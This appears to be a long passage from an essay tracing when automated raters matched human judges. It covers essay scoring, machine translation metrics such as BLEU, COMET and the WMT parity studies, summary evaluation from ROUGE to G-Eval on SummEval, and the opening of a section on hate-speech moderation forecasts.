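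The 0.9 points matter little because anyone can add them back. The extra 0.2 are harder to correct, because no school could reasonably adjust grades by ethnicity and the researchers could not tell what caused the difference. GPT-4o is now an old model, and graded examples would probably have helped it, so language models may be able to do better than these figures. But the figures show that reading for meaning does not by itself remove the group differences ETS had found with e-rater.

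### When the claim failed

The earliest plausible date for a computer matching human graders on essays is 1966, when Page first published his comparison of a computer with four teachers. This date is generous, because the test was small and the computer narrowly came last. The blind trial of 1995 is much more convincing, because the program agreed with ETS's raters better than they agreed with each other, on essays it had not seen before.

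Both dates apply to essays by people who were trying to write well. E-rater was far behind human readers in 2001 on essays that experts had designed to fool it, and its scores for BABEL's essays suggest that it was still behind in 2018. The 2012 results for set 2 are also a reason not to extend the 1995 date to every kind of school essay.

The year 1999 is too early to count as the date of adoption, because a person still graded every essay on the business school test. Texas began using a machine for most of its grading in spring 2024. That is a firm date for a large state testing program, although smaller programs may have stopped using human readers sooner. The change in Texas came 29 years after the blind trial and 58 years after Page's table of five judges.

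## Judging whether a translation is adequate

From the start, Page reported his essay grader's results in the same table as those of human teachers. For most of two decades, researchers who built automated raters for translation instead treated human ratings as correct and reported how closely each program matched them, but rarely how closely another person would have. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ranked people alongside the programs, and the people often ranked level with the programs or below them.

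### Adequacy, fluency and error spans

A translation is adequate if it keeps the meaning of the original, and fluent if it reads naturally. It can easily be one without the other. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" The English is fluent, but both the speaker and the language are wrong. The paper gives this translation an illustrative score of 25%.

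WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs one contest for translation systems and another for the programs that rate them. Its human raters used to give each translation a single score. They now also mark error spans (the exact words that are wrong) and label each error minor or major. Under one scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater also names the type of error, and a formula takes off one point for each minor error and five for each major one. Under a simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), the rater marks the spans and then picks a score between 0% ("broken") and 100% ("perfect").

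A sentence usually has many correct translations, so nobody can write an answer key for translation. This is the main reason researchers called human rating the gold standard and checked other evaluation methods against it. The organisers of the 2025 WMT contest still held that view when they published a provisional ranking by automated raters, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They wrote that human evaluation is "more reliable" and would replace their ranking. This is a claim about how well automated ratings match human ones, so evidence that the two agree can count against it.

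### From shared words to language models

In 2002 Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". They offered it as a stand-in for skilled human judges when people would be too slow. BLEU compares a translation with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same text. It calculates the share of the translation's words that also appear in the reference (p₁), does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄), and combines the results:

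BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Tuesday because of the scandal." One system writes "The minister resigned on Thursday because of the scandal", which has the wrong day. Another writes "The scandal forced the minister to step down on Tuesday", which is correct.

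| Found in the reference | Wrong day | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Runs of two | 6 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
| Runs of three | 4 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Runs of four | 2 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.60 | 0 |

Papineni and his colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets, where the counts add up over hundreds of sentences and a score of exactly zero is very unlikely. But a system that paraphrases well still loses points across the test set. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, call this a severe limitation of BLEU and similar metrics.

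Learned metrics reduced the penalty for paraphrasing. COMET, from 2020, uses a neural network to turn the original, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It learned to predict scores that human raters had given in earlier years. A paraphrase has a similar meaning to the reference, so it should no longer lose many points. For the 2025 version of its MetricX metric, Google trained a language model with 12 billion parameters on public WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. Both metrics learn from human scores, as Page's method did, but their models process text much better.

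In 2023 Kocmi and Federmann introduced GEMBA, which needs no further training and uses a simple prompt to have GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 score a translation. It agreed with expert MQM ratings more closely than any earlier method when ranking whole translation systems on WMT's 2022 data.

Language models can also supply the training data for learned metrics, though so far not quite as well as people. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, had GPT-4o mark errors in about 31,000 passages, then trained some versions of COMET on those marks and others on human marks. From Chinese to English, the version trained on GPT-4o's marks correlated more strongly with human scores by one measure (0.51 against 0.47) and less strongly by two others. From English to German, it correlated less strongly by all three.

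### The 2018 parity dispute

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Hassan and colleagues described the test in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018). Bilingual crowd workers scored individual sentences out of context. The scores for machine and human translations differed by no more than chance would explain, which was how the researchers had defined parity.

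Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). When the translators compared single sentences for adequacy, they preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. When they compared whole documents, they preferred the human translation by 52% to 37%. On fluency, they preferred the human translation in both settings, by 51% to 32% for sentences and 50% to 22% for documents.

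A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice errors that depend on the rest of the document, such as a person's name changing between paragraphs. But the translators also saw a fluency gap in single sentences, which context can't explain, so their expertise probably mattered too. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) provides more direct evidence of this. In that study, professional translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did. Toral and colleagues also pointed out in the paper that half of the "Chinese" test material had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back.

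The dispute over machine translation also showed that human evaluation, the gold standard, could produce opposite results depending on who did the rating. In 2021 Freitag and colleagues at Google tested this on a larger scale in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had professional translators, who could see the full documents, mark errors in the output of the best systems from WMT's 2020 contest. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one WMT had obtained from crowd workers, and the experts clearly preferred human translations to machine ones.

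Freitag and colleagues also found that some learned metrics agreed with the experts better than the crowd workers did. By 2021, a program could outperform the kind of rater Microsoft had relied on in 2018. This is a fairly weak result, because those raters had trouble telling human translations from machine ones. To show that human judgment was no longer necessary, one would have to compare programs with experts.

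### People in the same rankings as programs

Proietti and colleagues found seven test sets, covering 2020 and 2022 to 2024, in which separate groups of people had rated the same translations. In each, they treated one set of expert MQM ratings as correct and scored all the other raters, human and automated, on how well they reproduced those ratings. They made sure that no person contributed to two of the sets of ratings they compared, since people tend to agree with themselves.

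The paper scores raters on two measures. The first is whether a rater ranks the translation systems correctly, with allowance for how certain each difference is. The second is whether a rater correctly ranks different translations of the same passage, including ties. The table gives the highest human score and the highest automated score in the paper's main results, as percentages.

| Test set | Ordering systems: people | Ordering systems: programs | Ordering translations: people | Ordering translations: programs |
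|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 92.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| 2022 English–German | 94.5 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 87.2 | 87.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 English–German | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 95.5 | 93.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

People were well ahead of the best programs on the 2020 sets. On nearly all the later sets, the best programs matched or beat them. The top automated scores for 2022 come from versions of MetricX built in 2023, which Proietti and colleagues ran on the older data.

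The table somewhat overstates how well the programs did against people. It includes many programs but only a few groups of people, so the best program was more likely to have scored well by luck. In the 2024 set, the human raters used ESA while the ratings treated as correct came from MQM, which may favor programs trained on MQM data. Still, even the raters who used MQM ranked below several programs at ordering the 2023 English–German translations. People who gave only an overall score did much worse, ranking sixth at ordering systems and sixteenth at ordering translations on the 2022 English–German set.

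Proietti and colleagues nevertheless thought it premature to call this parity. They suspect that the measure for ordering translations favors raters whose scores can take any value, which is unfair to people, who choose from a limited set of scores. They also doubt the quality of some human ratings. On the 2023 English–German set, most human raters ranked equal to BLEU at ordering systems, which is strange for trained raters, though only 145 passages had enough ratings to use.

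The most damaging result comes from a program that is given only the translation, not the original, so it can judge fluency but cannot check whether the meaning is right. It did as well as the human raters of 2024 at ranking systems, and better at ranking translations. If a program can do that well without the original, a high score on these texts is poor evidence that a person or a program has judged adequacy.

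A program can also do well by learning the habits of the particular people whose ratings count as correct. Proietti and colleagues cite a 2024 metric that agreed exceptionally closely with such raters because its developers had explicitly fitted it to them.

A metric also becomes less reliable when developers train their translation systems to score well on it. Lavie and colleagues recalculated their 2025 results using only systems whose developers were unlikely to have done this. The 2022 version of COMET's ranking of systems then agreed noticeably better with people's (0.77 instead of 0.71). Agreement barely changed for GPT-4.1, which few developers would have used as a training target.

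### Locating the errors

For the 2025 contest, WMT deliberately chose harder texts and added languages. In one part, programs had to mark the spans of text that contained translation errors. Lavie and colleagues scored the results by character-level F1, which combines the share of the program's marked text that the annotator also marked with the share of the annotator's marked text that the program found. The three main entries, all based on language models, averaged between 9% and 13%, while a second human annotator averaged 47%.

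The human figure is given as 47%, but the fourteen language pairs listed in the same table average 40%, and four of them raise even that average. In translations into Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, annotators often marked a whole passage as wrong because the system had invented the text or used the wrong language, dialect or script, and two people who both mark everything agree perfectly on where the errors are. Over the other ten pairs, the second annotator averages 27% and the best entry 11%. For translations into Japanese and Chinese, the second annotator reached only 12%, and the best entries reached 10% and 9%. People were still clearly ahead in 2025, although they often disagreed with each other on this task.

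Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, obtained a very different result less than a year later. Three professional linguists marked errors in 600 translations from English to Russian. The researchers then measured how well one linguist, and a range of programs, reproduced the marks of the other two. Their best program collects error reports from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and has Claude merge them. Its F1 was 52%, compared with 45.5% for the linguist, and it found 82% of the serious errors, compared with 65%. (This version of F1 gives credit for marking the right place without requiring exact boundaries, so nobody should compare these figures with WMT's.)

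The linguist did better than the merged program at choosing which of two translations had the better MQM score, a task that had looked easier for machines. The linguist was right 75.3% of the time and the program 69.3%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 74.7% of the time, so it is hard to say that people have much of a lead here either.

Popov and colleagues chose this design after comparing many on the same 600 translations, so its score on them is slightly inflated. They also tried it on five other language pairs with public annotations, which is a fairer test. It located errors better than a second annotator did in translations from English to German, Chinese to English and Czech to German, but slightly worse from English to Chinese and clearly worse from English to Italian.

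Flawed labels may partly explain the Italian and Chinese results. On the English–Russian texts, WMT's own annotators had found only 12% of the errors that the linguists marked. A program that finds the rest will seem to invent errors, while a second WMT annotator is likely to skip the same kinds of error and so will look more accurate. Wang and colleagues give an example of a missed error. A system had translated a Chinese sentence meaning that a battery is in use as "The battery is working", and GPT-4o marked "working" as a serious error, which they thought was right. But GPT-4o also marked about twice as many errors per passage as people did, and they concluded that language models are too critical overall, so some of the extra errors are probably not errors.

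### Seventy language pairs and one dialect

The broadest comparison is less favorable to machines. Almaghout and colleagues at Apple compared four models with human annotators on WMT data from 2023 and 2025 and on an in-house set of long web texts in 70 language pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, replacing one annotator at a time with a model.

On ESA scores for the 2025 data, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and type of text. It did significantly worse in 20, and the other 16 showed no clear difference. The weakest model, GPT-OSS-120B, was ahead in 3 and behind in 32.

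On the 70 pairs, which used MQM, two of the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other for translations from English. When neither language was English, three models did better than people, but this result is less impressive because human agreement was lowest on those pairs. For Hindi and Thai, two rounds of professional annotation of translations from English agreed no better than chance. For both people and models, average agreement was far below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues concluded that neither people nor models are reliable in most settings.

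None of the four models was among the strongest available when the researchers ran them in April and May 2026. The researchers also turned reasoning off for two and set it low for a third. Popov and colleagues got much better results from stronger models and carefully chosen examples, so the Apple figures are probably a low estimate of what automated raters could do in 2026. The low human agreement does not depend on the choice of model.

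WMT asked for translations into Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% of the systems' output was in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The instructions said to give zero to a translation in the wrong language or variety. People did so, and their agreement was above 0.90. The models judging the translations had the same instruction but gave high scores because the meaning was accurate. Their agreement with people was below zero, meaning they disagreed more than random scores would.

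Other automated raters had similar trouble in the 2025 contest, where Lavie and colleagues tested how well each could identify disastrous translations. For Egyptian Arabic, the second annotator's F1 was 98% and the best program's was 84%. Claude 4 scored 77%, while a program that called every translation disastrous would have scored about 75%, because most of them were. In Russian and Icelandic, where wrong dialects and scripts were not the main problem, the best programs did slightly better than the second annotator.

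### People who correct the machine's marks

Some researchers now have people start from a machine's annotations. Almaghout and colleagues describe two experiments from 2025. In one, by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, annotators who saw a program's suggestions marked 1.6 errors per passage, compared with 0.5 without help. Skipping passages in which the program flagged no errors cut the budget by 24%. In the other, Riley and colleagues had people revise automatic MQM annotations, which revealed errors that had gone unnoticed and saved up to 12% of the time.

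Having people start from a machine's error marks seems sensible when people miss most errors and machines mark too many. But their ratings will probably end up closer to the machine's than if they had started from an unmarked translation, so those ratings are a poor standard for testing that machine.

Leaving people out altogether saves much more. Popov and colleagues estimate that having one professional linguist go through 10,000 translated passages once costs about $48,920. Their merged program costs $1,720, and GPT-5.4 alone costs $85.

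Changing what raters see can also improve human ratings. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed raters several translations of the same document at once. In a test with 12 models translating from English to Japanese, this made the ratings faster and less noisy. WMT (2026) used scores of this kind as the standard for that year's automated raters.

### The 2026 contest

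*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces some of the 2026 contest's results. Judges based on Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for agreement with people, averaged over two tasks, ranking translation systems and scoring single passages. COMET's 2022 version scored 0.74, and chrF scored within 0.01 of that, although it only counts runs of letters shared with a reference translation. On single passages alone, the language models scored 0.74 and chrF scored 0.60.

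A year earlier, chrF had been among the best at rating single passages, and general-purpose language models had been among the worst. Two likely reasons for the reversal are newer models and a change in the measure WMT used. Proietti and colleagues thought the previous measure was unfair to raters that give round scores. The published comparison has no second human rater, so it cannot show whether the newer models match people.

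The Tencent team made that comparison for its own judge, which combines two Chinese language models. Ten professional annotators who had majored in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. The judge picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for the annotators, and only three of the ten did better than the judge. Experts had produced the correct answers by revising the annotators' scores, which should have favored the annotators. The team also reports that the judge's scores varied far less than the annotators' did, but this is a weaker point because it compares repeated scores from one judge with scores from ten different people.

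Much smaller models may be enough for ranking translation systems. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run privately, correlated more strongly with human judgments of whole systems than human annotators did with each other.

### Dates for scores and for errors

Programs matched crowd raters at judging translation systems by 2021, when Freitag and colleagues published their comparison. They matched experts who mark errors by June 2025, when Proietti and colleagues published theirs, although the programs that did so dated from 2023. Proietti and colleagues would not call this parity, and their doubts about the texts are a good reason to apply the 2025 date only to ranking systems and translations on WMT's older, easier test sets.

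The claim that locating translation errors needs human judgment can reasonably be said to have stopped holding no earlier than October 2026, and that date applies to professional linguists working from English to Russian. The program behind that result also beat a second annotator on three other language pairs, but not on Italian or Chinese. No comparable result exists for Egyptian Arabic, Maasai or Bhojpuri, and evidence from 2025 indicates that people were far better than programs at recognising when a translation was in the wrong language or dialect.

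In essay grading, Texas adopted automated scoring only 29 years after a program had convincingly matched human graders. Translation researchers adopted it long before any program could match an expert. Within a few years of 2002, they were using BLEU to choose between versions of their systems, because nobody could afford to hire raters for every experiment. Human evaluation still decided WMT's official ranking in 2025. The organisers used automated scores that year to choose which systems people would rate, and systems that wrote in the wrong dialect or script got through.

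## Judging summaries

Unlike a translation, a summary has to leave out most of the original, so two good summaries of the same article can have few facts in common. Anyone who rates a summary therefore has to judge what mattered in the article, as well as whether the summary is accurate.

Researchers often rate summaries on four qualities, which *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) defined for its raters. Coherence is the quality of the sentences taken together, since a summary "should not just be a heap of related information". Consistency means the article supports every statement in the summary. Fluency is the quality of each individual sentence, including its grammar. Relevance means the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest.

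A summary can do well on some of these and badly on others. One summary in their collection described how a guard at Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover, then added that the entire incident "was caught on a manhole cover". Experts gave it 4.7 out of 5 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency.

### What ROUGE counts

*ROUGE* (2004), short for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", introduced a program that compares a summary with summaries that people wrote. In its basic form, ROUGE calculates how much of the human text appears in the machine's, whereas BLEU, the translation metric, calculates the reverse.

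Suppose a person's summary is "A storm closed the airport for two days." A machine summary that reads "The airport closed a storm for two days" uses all eight of the person's words, so it scores 1.0 on single words. It also has four of the seven pairs of neighbouring words, so it scores 0.57 on pairs. A machine summary that reads "Bad weather halted flights until Thursday" scores zero on both, although it may be right.

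ROUGE cannot check consistency directly because its calculation doesn't use the article. Shuffling a summary's sentences hardly changes the score, so ROUGE is also a poor measure of coherence. It comes closest to measuring relevance, because the person who wrote the comparison summary has already decided what mattered. Fabbri and colleagues noted that ROUGE had nevertheless "remained the default automatic evaluation metric" 16 years after it appeared.

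### "The gold standard"

Researchers knew that ROUGE was crude, and several wrote that human ratings were still the standard. In October 2020, *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* called manual evaluation "the gold-standard in evaluation". In May 2021, *Towards Human-Free Automatic Quality Evaluation of German Summarization* described human evaluation as costly and subjective but "still considered to be the gold standard in summarization evaluation". In September 2021, Zhang and Bansal's *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* called human evaluation "reliable" and automatic metrics "sometimes poorly correlated with human judgment".

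These are matching claims about the programs available at the time, not claims that a program could never judge summaries. The purpose of all three papers was to test or improve automatic metrics.

Good evidence supported the claims. Metrics had seemed to correlate well with human judgment partly because researchers tested them on systems of very different quality, which even a crude metric can separate. But a researcher usually wants to know whether a new system is slightly better than an existing one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked only at pairs of systems whose automatic scores were about as close as they usually are in practice. On those pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment was "near 0".

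Language models then made the problem worse. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes a 2022 study in which researchers compared GPT-3 with systems trained specifically to summarize. GPT-3's summaries got much lower automatic scores, but people who saw the summaries side by side preferred GPT-3's. The researchers concluded that existing metrics could not reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries.

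### Experts, crowds and metrics in SummEval

Fabbri and colleagues collected the ratings that most later comparisons in this field depend on. They used 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each summarized by 16 systems, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities. Two of the experts had written about summarization in academic papers and the third in an undergraduate thesis.

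The correlation between the crowd's average scores and the experts' was close to zero. The crowd workers agreed with one another more (0.49) than the experts did at first (0.41), so they had not been answering at random. But they tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities, much as Page suspected teachers did when rating separate traits of an essay. One summary contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera" but got its facts right. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

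The experts then reviewed their largest disagreements, this time seeing each other's scores, and their agreement rose to 0.71. The review probably removed some careless mistakes, but it also means that the final ratings are not independent, and a machine has to match people who had already seen each other's scores.

Fabbri and colleagues next checked how well the metrics ranked the systems. They gave each metric 11 human-written summaries per article to compare with, instead of the one that came with the dataset. They compared the metrics' rankings with the experts' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. ROUGE's single-word version scored 0.25 for coherence and 0.41 for relevance. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 62% of system pairs as the experts did for coherence and 71% for relevance, compared with 50% for guessing.

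The metrics did better on consistency, where one version of ROUGE reached 0.71. This is surprising because ROUGE does not use the article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the systems of the time mostly copied sentences from the article, and copied sentences are usually true. A measure of how long the copied passages were reached 0.65 without checking whether anything was true.

### Asking a model to rate

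*G-Eval*, which appeared on March 29, 2023, does not use a human-written summary. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) give GPT-4 a description of the task and a definition of one quality. The definition of coherence comes almost word for word from SummEval. GPT-4 first writes its own instructions. For coherence, these were to identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and then choose a score from 1 to 5. Liu, Iter and colleagues then give GPT-4 a second prompt with these instructions, the article and the summary, and ask only for the score.

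Models tend to score summaries in whole numbers and to favor one score, often 3, so many summaries tie. Liu and colleagues therefore ask GPT-4 for 20 scores per summary and average them. If it gives 3 twelve times and 4 eight times, the summary gets 3.4.

The table shows correlations with the experts' scores on SummEval. They are lower than the figures for ranking systems because they measure whether a metric can rank different summaries of the same article, which is harder. UniEval is a 2022 metric built on a smaller neural network.

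| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, single words | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

With GPT-4, the average was 0.514, compared with 0.192 for ROUGE. UniEval had already reached 0.474, though Liu and colleagues describe the GPT-4 result as beating all earlier methods by a large margin. Most of the gain came from the better model, and the prompting scheme contributed little, since GPT-4 still reached 0.500 without the written instructions and 0.502 without the averaging.

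The comparison included no human raters, so it can't show whether GPT-4 had matched people. In May 2023, *Is Summary Useful or Not?* still described human evaluation as "considered the gold standard for evaluating generated summaries".

*A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (July 2024) reported a bolder conclusion, that language models could evaluate summaries "as effectively as humans". Ratings from GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B had correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 with human ratings on accuracy, coverage and overall quality. On clarity, the correlations were 0.67 to 0.8 but not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.8 can only miss significance with about six data points or fewer, so the study has too little evidence to date when models matched people at this task.

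### Do models favor machine-written summaries?

Liu and colleagues raised this objection to their own method, G-Eval. In the collection they used, freelance writers and GPT-3.5 had summarized the same news articles, and people had judged which summary was better. G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even where people had preferred the freelancers' summaries. The gap was less than a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

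This may be bias, because a model could give high ratings to the same qualities that another model tends to produce in its summaries. But agreement among the people who made those comparisons was only 0.07, barely better than chance. Many of their preferences for the freelancer could have gone the other way with different people, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4 was wrong.

*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) has evidence that is harder to dismiss. Several models rated summaries by several models, and each evaluator tended to favor the summaries its own underlying model had written, though those summaries can't all have been the best. The effect was stronger when the evaluator had no human-written summary to compare with, as in G-Eval.

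### The first passes on SummEval

In January 2025, Calderon and colleagues ran their replacement test on SummEval's expert ratings. None of their six models passed with instructions alone, even with the 0.2 margin for experts. Two passed when the prompt also included four rated examples. Over repeated samples of 100 ratings, GPT-4o-mini beat an average of 77% of the experts and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 59%. Calderon and colleagues think the examples helped the models use the scale as the experts did.

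In separate tests of the four qualities, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. This is surprising because coherence and relevance are more subjective, and the experts had disagreed about them most. The likely reason is that nearly every summary in SummEval got close to full marks for consistency and fluency, with most systems averaging above 4.6 out of 5 on both. A judge slightly stricter than the experts will therefore lose to them on many items, while one that gives almost every summary a five will do well.

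The results for one weak model fit this explanation. Ratings from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet Mistral did at least as well as an expert on 62% of ratings, the highest figure of the six models, while GPT-4o did so on 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the lopsided scores.

Omar and colleagues returned to SummEval in November 2026 with the AltRA-Test, which replaces one of three people's ratings with a model's and checks whether agreement falls. Agreement among the three experts was 0.60, and it rose to 0.65 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of them. If Gemini used each score about as often as the experts did, its agreement with a typical expert was about 0.68, higher than the experts' agreement with each other.

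Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 0.61, was the only other judge of the eleven to pass. GPT-5.6 Terra lowered the panel's agreement to 0.54 and failed. The older test was more lenient. Even with its margin cut to 0.1, six of the eleven passed, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that lowered the panel's agreement to 0.50 at best. Omar and colleagues describe the ratings only as "summary quality", so their result does not show which of the four qualities Gemini can judge.

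### Why this benchmark may flatter the machine

SummEval has been public since 2020. Calderon and colleagues warn that some models may have seen it in training, in which case a model might partly be reproducing the experts' scores from its training data.

The summaries also come from systems that date from 2017 to 2019, and some of the summaries have obvious faults, like a word repeated three times. Current models rarely write that badly, so a judge now has to notice a slightly misleading emphasis or a plausible detail that the article doesn't contain. SummEval also doesn't test whether Gemini would favor its own summaries, since Gemini wrote none of them.

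ROUGE and competing metrics had already had a similar problem. Fabbri and colleagues cite Peyrard's 2019 finding that the standard metrics agreed with one another on the weaker summaries used to validate them, but disagreed widely on the better summaries from newer systems. A judge that does well on SummEval could have the same problem with summaries written in 2026.

Newer summaries would make a fairer test, but people may not agree enough about them for the results to mean much. Agreement on GPT-3.5's summaries is 0.07, far below the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend for their test. Part of the difficulty with good short summaries may be that people no longer share a judgment for a machine to match.

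### Checking facts, one claim at a time

Factual consistency is less a matter of taste, because the source usually either supports a statement in a summary or doesn't. It was also the systems' most serious failing. Fabbri and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30% of machine-written summaries contained invented facts. They also cite research from 2020 that found metrics like ROUGE insufficient for studying the problem.

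One way to check a summary is to turn it into questions and see whether the source gives the same answers. QAGS, a metric from 2020, does this automatically. Another way is to split the summary into separate claims and check whether the source supports each one. Zhang and Bansal's method instead measures coverage. People list the facts in a human-written summary, and a language model checks whether the machine's summary contains each one. In their fully automatic version, a program also lists the facts.

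Counting shared words works as a measure of consistency only when systems copy from the article. Liu and colleagues tested this on two sets of news summaries. On the set whose summaries stay close to the article's wording, one version of ROUGE had a correlation of 0.42 with people's judgments of consistency. On the set with more rewriting, the correlation fell to 0.08. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.69 and 0.54. Having a model work through a checklist also seems to help. *Check-Eval* (2024), which uses this method, reached 0.605 for consistency on SummEval, compared with 0.507 for G-Eval.

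By 2026, the human labels were often the weaker part of such comparisons, as in the mislabeled news summaries that Atasoy and colleagues re-examined. *Averaging Bias* (2026), whose subtitle describes human labels as "not locally faithful", also examines their faults. To check the paper's model judges, an annotator judged each of the 492 sentences in 100 summaries without seeing the models' judgments. The best model, Qwen3-32B, differed from the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, differed on up to 29%.

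An error rate of 10% is no better than that of a judge that approves everything, if nine sentences in ten are faithful. The models were also compared with only one person's labels, so the figures don't show how often a second person would have disagreed. Qwen3-32B is a fairly small model by 2026 standards, and stronger ones would probably do better.

### Meetings and books

A person can read a news article in a few minutes and check a summary against it. Checking a summary of a long text takes much longer. A statement about a novel can also be false without contradicting any single passage. To tell that a summary has a character's motive wrong, a reader may have to connect events from several chapters.

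To limit the cost of having people read whole books, *FABLES* (2024) recruited freelancers who said they had already read particular English-language novels published in 2023 or 2024. Five language models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into claims. A reader of the book then judged whether each claim was faithful to it, and could consult the full text. The readers also commented on each summary as a whole, which matters because a list of claims can't show what the summary left out.

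This is a stronger human standard than SummEval's, although it depends on people being honest about what they have read and remembering it well. It also already relies on GPT-4 to extract the claims, and if GPT-4 garbles one, the reader judges a claim that isn't in the summary.

Meetings are shorter than books, but multiple speakers and decisions that change halfway through can make them hard to summarize. *What's under the hood* (2024) had experts mark several types of error in meeting summaries and compared the marks with the scores of existing metrics. No metric tracked all the types well. Most of the metrics were older ones, including ROUGE, so this is evidence against them, but we can infer little from it about what a current language model could do.

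None of these studies shows when, if ever, a model matched human judges on long texts. Finding out would take at least two people who know the same book and judge the same claims separately, so that a model could be compared with them.

### Four years, six years and no date yet

For short news summaries, how long the claim held depends on which test counts. The clearest early statement that human judgment was the standard dates from October 2020. Calderon and colleagues published the first passing results on SummEval in January 2025, a little over four years later, but the test allowed a generous margin and the models passed only after being given examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro's much stronger result was published in November 2026, just over six years after the claim.

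Both dates are for matching experts. Crowd workers were easy to match, because their scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores, and even ROUGE's correlation was slightly higher. For books and other long documents, there is still no date for matching experts, more than six years after the same 2020 statement.

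## Recognising toxic and hateful speech

Social media moderators disagree about what counts as hateful, and they take down posts and close accounts based on those judgments. On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), told the US Senate he was optimistic that "over a five-to-10-year period" AI tools would handle "some of the linguistic nuances" of such content, though "today we're just not there on that", Quartz reported.

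### What people expected in 2018

Zuckerberg's forecast was due to come true between April 2023 and April 2028, which makes it unusually easy to check. It was also fairly modest, because he expected tools to become more accurate at "flagging things to our systems", which could happen even if people still made every final decision.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech, was much more pessimistic. In a Washington Post article that NDTV republished, he called AI "extremely far off from being able to understand social context and nuance". He gave no date, so it is hard to say how soon AI would have had to do this to prove him wrong. But he also compared AI with people, saying it was "way short of human capabilities", and pointed out that even people struggle to tell hate speech from a parody of it. His other objection was that AI appealed to Zuckerberg as a way of "getting someone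 else to take responsibility".

Robyn Caplan, a researcher at the think tank Data & Society, told the Post that representatives of similar platforms trusted AI to flag questionable posts but not to remove them. She considered it "not only necessary but desirable" for people to determine context. A test could show that people are no longer necessary for this, but whether it is desirable to use them is a separate question.

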